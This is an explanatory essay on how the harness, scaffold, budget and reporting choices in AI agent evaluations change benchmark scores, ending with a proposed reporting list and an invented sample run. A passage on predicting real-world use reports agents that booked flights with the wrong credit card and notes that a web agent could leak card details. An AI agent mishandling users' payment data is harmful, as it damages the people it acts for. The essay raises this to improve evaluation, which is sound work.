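The same model can score differently in different harnesses, so the best choice of harness depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. To compare two models, an evaluator should run both in the same simple scaffold with the same budget. A government or developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most the model can do, which takes a large budget and a scaffold that brings out its best work. A company that wants to predict how useful a model will be should test the product its employees would use, at a price it would pay.

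| | Comparing models | Estimating the most a model can do | Predicting performance in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | One simple scaffold for all | The strongest available, tailored if necessary | The product people will run |
| Budget | The same for every model | Large, with the score shown at each point | What a user would pay |
| Attempts and feedback | The same for every model | What a capable user or attacker would have | What an ordinary user would have |
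| Main risk | The scaffold suits one model better | The tailoring fits only this test | The product or its price changes |

These choices can conflict. A budget large enough for a safety decision may be far more than a company would spend, and a product built around one developer's models is a poor choice for a neutral scaffold.

### Comparing models

Two writers in an Epoch AI newsletter, giving their own views rather than the organization's, think a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually good enough for comparing models. They warn that customizing the scaffold for each model makes direct comparisons difficult and risks "hill-climbing", in which the evaluator keeps adjusting the setup to raise the score on that particular test.

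Comparisons of models in a common scaffold used to be rare. When Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks for their leaderboard, they found only two where anyone had run four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold.

ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons between models on ARC-AGI-3. The harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which provides the information needed to solve each game. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human can, and it believes such a future system should succeed under these conditions.

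However, the same rules can lower one model's score more than another's. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before acting and to keep that reasoning for later turns. In July 2026, it found that the official harness discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled. A model that had learned to put everything important in its visible notes would probably have lost less under the official rules.

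The same problem could arise at Epoch AI. Its documentation lists Chat Completions as its interface for OpenAI models, and OpenAI advises developers to replace that older interface.

ARC Prize responded by reporting labeled scores from both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter on its leaderboard. According to the website Noqta, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, would allow general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". This rule would permit retained reasoning and forbid a program written for one game. It is harder to apply to a general feature that a developer improved with the benchmark in mind.

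Zhang and colleagues accept a single fixed harness as one valid method, but point out that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others. Their alternative is to run at least two models in at least two harnesses, with the tasks, machines and stopping rules held constant. In this invented example, the choice of scaffold decides which model wins:

| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Gain in points |
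|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Model B | 55% | 58% | +3 |

Averaged over both scaffolds, B is 1.5 points ahead of A. The elaborate scaffold adds 6.5 points on average, but A gains 7 points more from it than B does. Statisticians call this difference in gains an interaction, and measuring it requires more than one scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues tried this method with three models and three harnesses on 100 software tasks, running each combination twice. GPT-5.4 came first in the simplest harness, Kimi K2.6 in the middle one and GLM-5.1 in the most elaborate, so the winner of a single-harness evaluation would have depended on the harness chosen.

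However, the winners led by only 0.5 to 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models under each pair of harnesses and found that the order reversed in six of the nine cases. If the three models were equally good and only chance decided their order, we would expect about 4.5 reversals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that close rankings are unreliable, but weak evidence that particular harnesses suit particular models.

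Zhang and colleagues also calculated that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model. They had deliberately chosen models that were almost tied on another leaderboard, which kept the model variance small, and their simplest harness had no retries or error recovery. The ratio would probably be much lower for a wider range of models in well-maintained scaffolds.

Testing several harnesses doesn't have to be expensive. Zhang and colleagues list a total cost of about $216 for the final runs of all nine combinations, with a limit of 50 turns per run. An evaluator who can't afford a second harness for every model could use one only for the top few, where a small effect might change the ranking.

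### Estimating the most a model can do

The Epoch AI newsletter recommends leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the limits of current AI, although these products make results harder to reproduce and take more engineering work. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the score as a curve over a wide range of token budgets, so that readers can see whether it was still rising when the test stopped. To track progress, evaluators should compare old and new models over the same range of budgets and under the same rules.

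McFadyen and colleagues used one deliberately simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. More elaborate methods, such as branching into several approaches or using a verifier to guide the search, might improve performance at every token budget. An evaluator making a safety decision therefore needs to try better scaffolds as well as larger budgets.

Testing over such a wide range can use many tokens. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues had 23,880 runs with limits totalling about 329 billion tokens, but most runs used far less than their limit because the model began repeating an answer. Evaluators can also save tokens by getting the whole curve from one long run instead of running each budget separately. This doesn't work if the harness shows the model how much budget is left or forces it to submit near the end.

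Long runs still leave less money for repeat runs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their leaderboard and could afford only one run of most combinations. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. An evaluator with limited funds could test the full range of budgets on a random sample of tasks and use a smaller budget for the rest.

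A second objection is that a tailored scaffold may help only on the tasks it was built for. The Decoder reports that, in a test the ARC Prize Foundation ran with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game that the builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. Evaluators can guard against this by developing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

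How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If a tailored scaffold lets a model break into a particular system, the break-in is real, however much tuning it took. But only tests on new targets can show whether the model could break into other systems.

General-purpose tools can also raise a score, even when the scaffold doesn't contain the solution. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and predicting patrol movements. The model created these programs during the game, so they are better evidence of its ability than strategies supplied by a human. ARC Prize still treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

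### Predicting performance in use

Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and identify the Pareto frontier, the agents that offer the best accuracy for a given amount of money. They also allow mixtures of agents on the frontier. If agent A scores 20% for $10 and agent B scores 40% for $110, sending a random half of the tasks to each would give about 30% for $60. An agent that scores 28% for $60 is therefore not on the frontier.

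In tests of models available in 2025, the most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one of nine benchmarks. On a data-analysis benchmark, o4-mini scored 27%, 3 points less than GPT-5, for about a fifth of the cost. A leaderboard based only on accuracy would rank GPT-5 first and give buyers no reason to consider the cheaper model.

Rankings by dollar cost can go out of date quickly because prices change. OpenAI, for example, cut o3's price by 80% after its release. When Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks rather than one. If evaluators publish token counts as well as costs, readers can recalculate the ranking at current prices.

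Accuracy and cost don't measure how bad an agent's failures are. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. In their logs, they found agents that used the wrong credit card to book a flight. A company that plans to let an agent make purchases should measure such errors separately.

OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction, because those settings match ChatGPT and Codex. This is a good argument for using them to predict how OpenAI's products will perform. It is weaker for comparing developers, since a rival could ask for its own preferred settings for the same reason.

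Zhang and colleagues argue that a reader who treats the score as a ranking of models needs to know how much of it came from the harness. They are replying to the objection that separating the model from the harness is artificial because users always get both. They agree that this is true in practice and that improvements to the harness are real gains.

Products and services also change without warning. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the provider Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day it came out, so runs from before and after the switch appeared to test the same model. A report on a product should include the exact version, if the provider reveals it, and the dates of the runs.

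### What developers disclose

Developers publish very different amounts of detail. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Anthropic listed every website it had blocked, while DeepSeek reportedly didn't specify which tools its model had used.

The opening lines of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement give the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the harness. OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation saying that Astra surpassed the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. ARC Prize explains on its own page that this figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness, and lists Astra's score and cost in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

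People can easily drop such labels when they repeat a score. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison mentioned both harnesses in his post about Astra. TNW later acknowledged that its launch coverage had made the misleading comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Willison reports that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. The score therefore doesn't measure success on the first try, but readers can't tell from this phrase whether the attempts were independent or whether the model learned that earlier ones had failed.

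OpenAI gave much more detail when it argued that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness had underrated its model. It named the interface, the two settings it had changed and the reasoning effort, and stated that the scores came from the public games. It also noted that its context limit was 175,000 tokens, while the official limit was 175,000 characters. Developers could report the same details for scores they are not defending.

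Published logs can expose test problems to future models, which is one reason to withhold information. Kapoor and colleagues released all their agent logs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, to encourage research on how agents behave. Epoch AI is more cautious and makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before opening its log viewer, which keeps bots from collecting the contents as training data. ARC Prize publishes model outputs, running times, costs and task scores for its public tests.

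Evaluators who keep their test problems private should still report their settings, because a list of tools, limits and rules doesn't reveal the problems. They can also publish results for each problem under a code number, so that other researchers can compare two models problem by problem without seeing the problems themselves.

Disclosure also doesn't prevent selective reporting, which Zhang and colleagues leave as an open question. A developer could try 20 harnesses, publish only the best result and describe that harness in full. The description would be accurate, but choosing the best result would still inflate the score. Reporting how many harnesses the developer tried would help, as would having an outsider run the evaluation with a fixed harness.

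### A reporting list

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven groups of settings: the machine and limits, tools, context, the agent loop, logging, checks on the output, and permissions. Their short example omits the limit of 4,096 tokens on each reply, which could matter a lot but appears only in a separate list of model settings. The card also has no fields for the number of attempts, oracle feedback, cost or uncertainty.

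The list below adds them. The second column describes an invented run on a mathematics benchmark.

| What to report | Invented run |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Comparing models |
| Model and settings | Example-3, version of September 1, 2026; high reasoning effort; default temperature; replies of up to 64,000 tokens; reasoning kept between calls |
| Scaffold | ReAct loop in Inspect, with code and prompt published; best of three prompts on 10 public problems |
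| Tools and versions | Python 3.12 with SymPy 1.13.3; variables persist between calls; 60 seconds per call; 8 GB of memory |
| Network access | None |
| Budget and how it is counted | 2,000,000 tokens per run, input plus output; resent and cached text counts in full |
| Compaction | The same model summarizes older messages at 120,000 tokens; these calls count toward the budget |
| Submission and feedback | One submission, no feedback; forced submission from 1,700,000 tokens; no answer scores 0 |
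| Attempts | Four independent runs on each of 120 problems; the score is the average |
| Exclusions | Two further problems with wrong stored answers, dropped before testing; seven runs repeated after connection errors |
| Score and uncertainty | 45% (216 of 480 runs); standard error of 3.9 points, calculated across problems; 95% interval from 37% to 53% |
| Cost | $435 in total, or about $2 per correct answer |
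| Tokens in an average run | 110,000 new input, 430,000 cached input, 60,000 output |
| Prices per million tokens | $2 new input, $0.20 cached input, $10 output |
| Logs | Complete for public problems; results by code number for private ones |

Settings that look minor may have a large effect on scores. ARC Prize measured 17.5% for Astra in the Standard harness at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum setting also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $38,000. On GPQA Diamond, where settings have mattered less for recent models, the Epoch AI newsletter found that four evaluation libraries used four different prompts and three different default temperatures.

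The entry on exclusions should cover models as well as problems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a cut-off of $10,000 per run. Astra's cheapest run cost more than $17,000, so a rule like this can keep a leading model off a leaderboard. Readers who don't know about the cut-off might assume nobody had tested the missing models.

The scoring rule should be reported along with the number of attempts. If the model in the invented example solved 73 of the 120 problems at least once and 35 in all four attempts, its score could be reported as 61% or 29% instead of 45%.

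Readers can use the token counts and prices to recalculate the cost when prices change. An average run cost about 91 cents, including 60 cents for output. If the provider halved its price for output, the same 480 runs would cost about $291.
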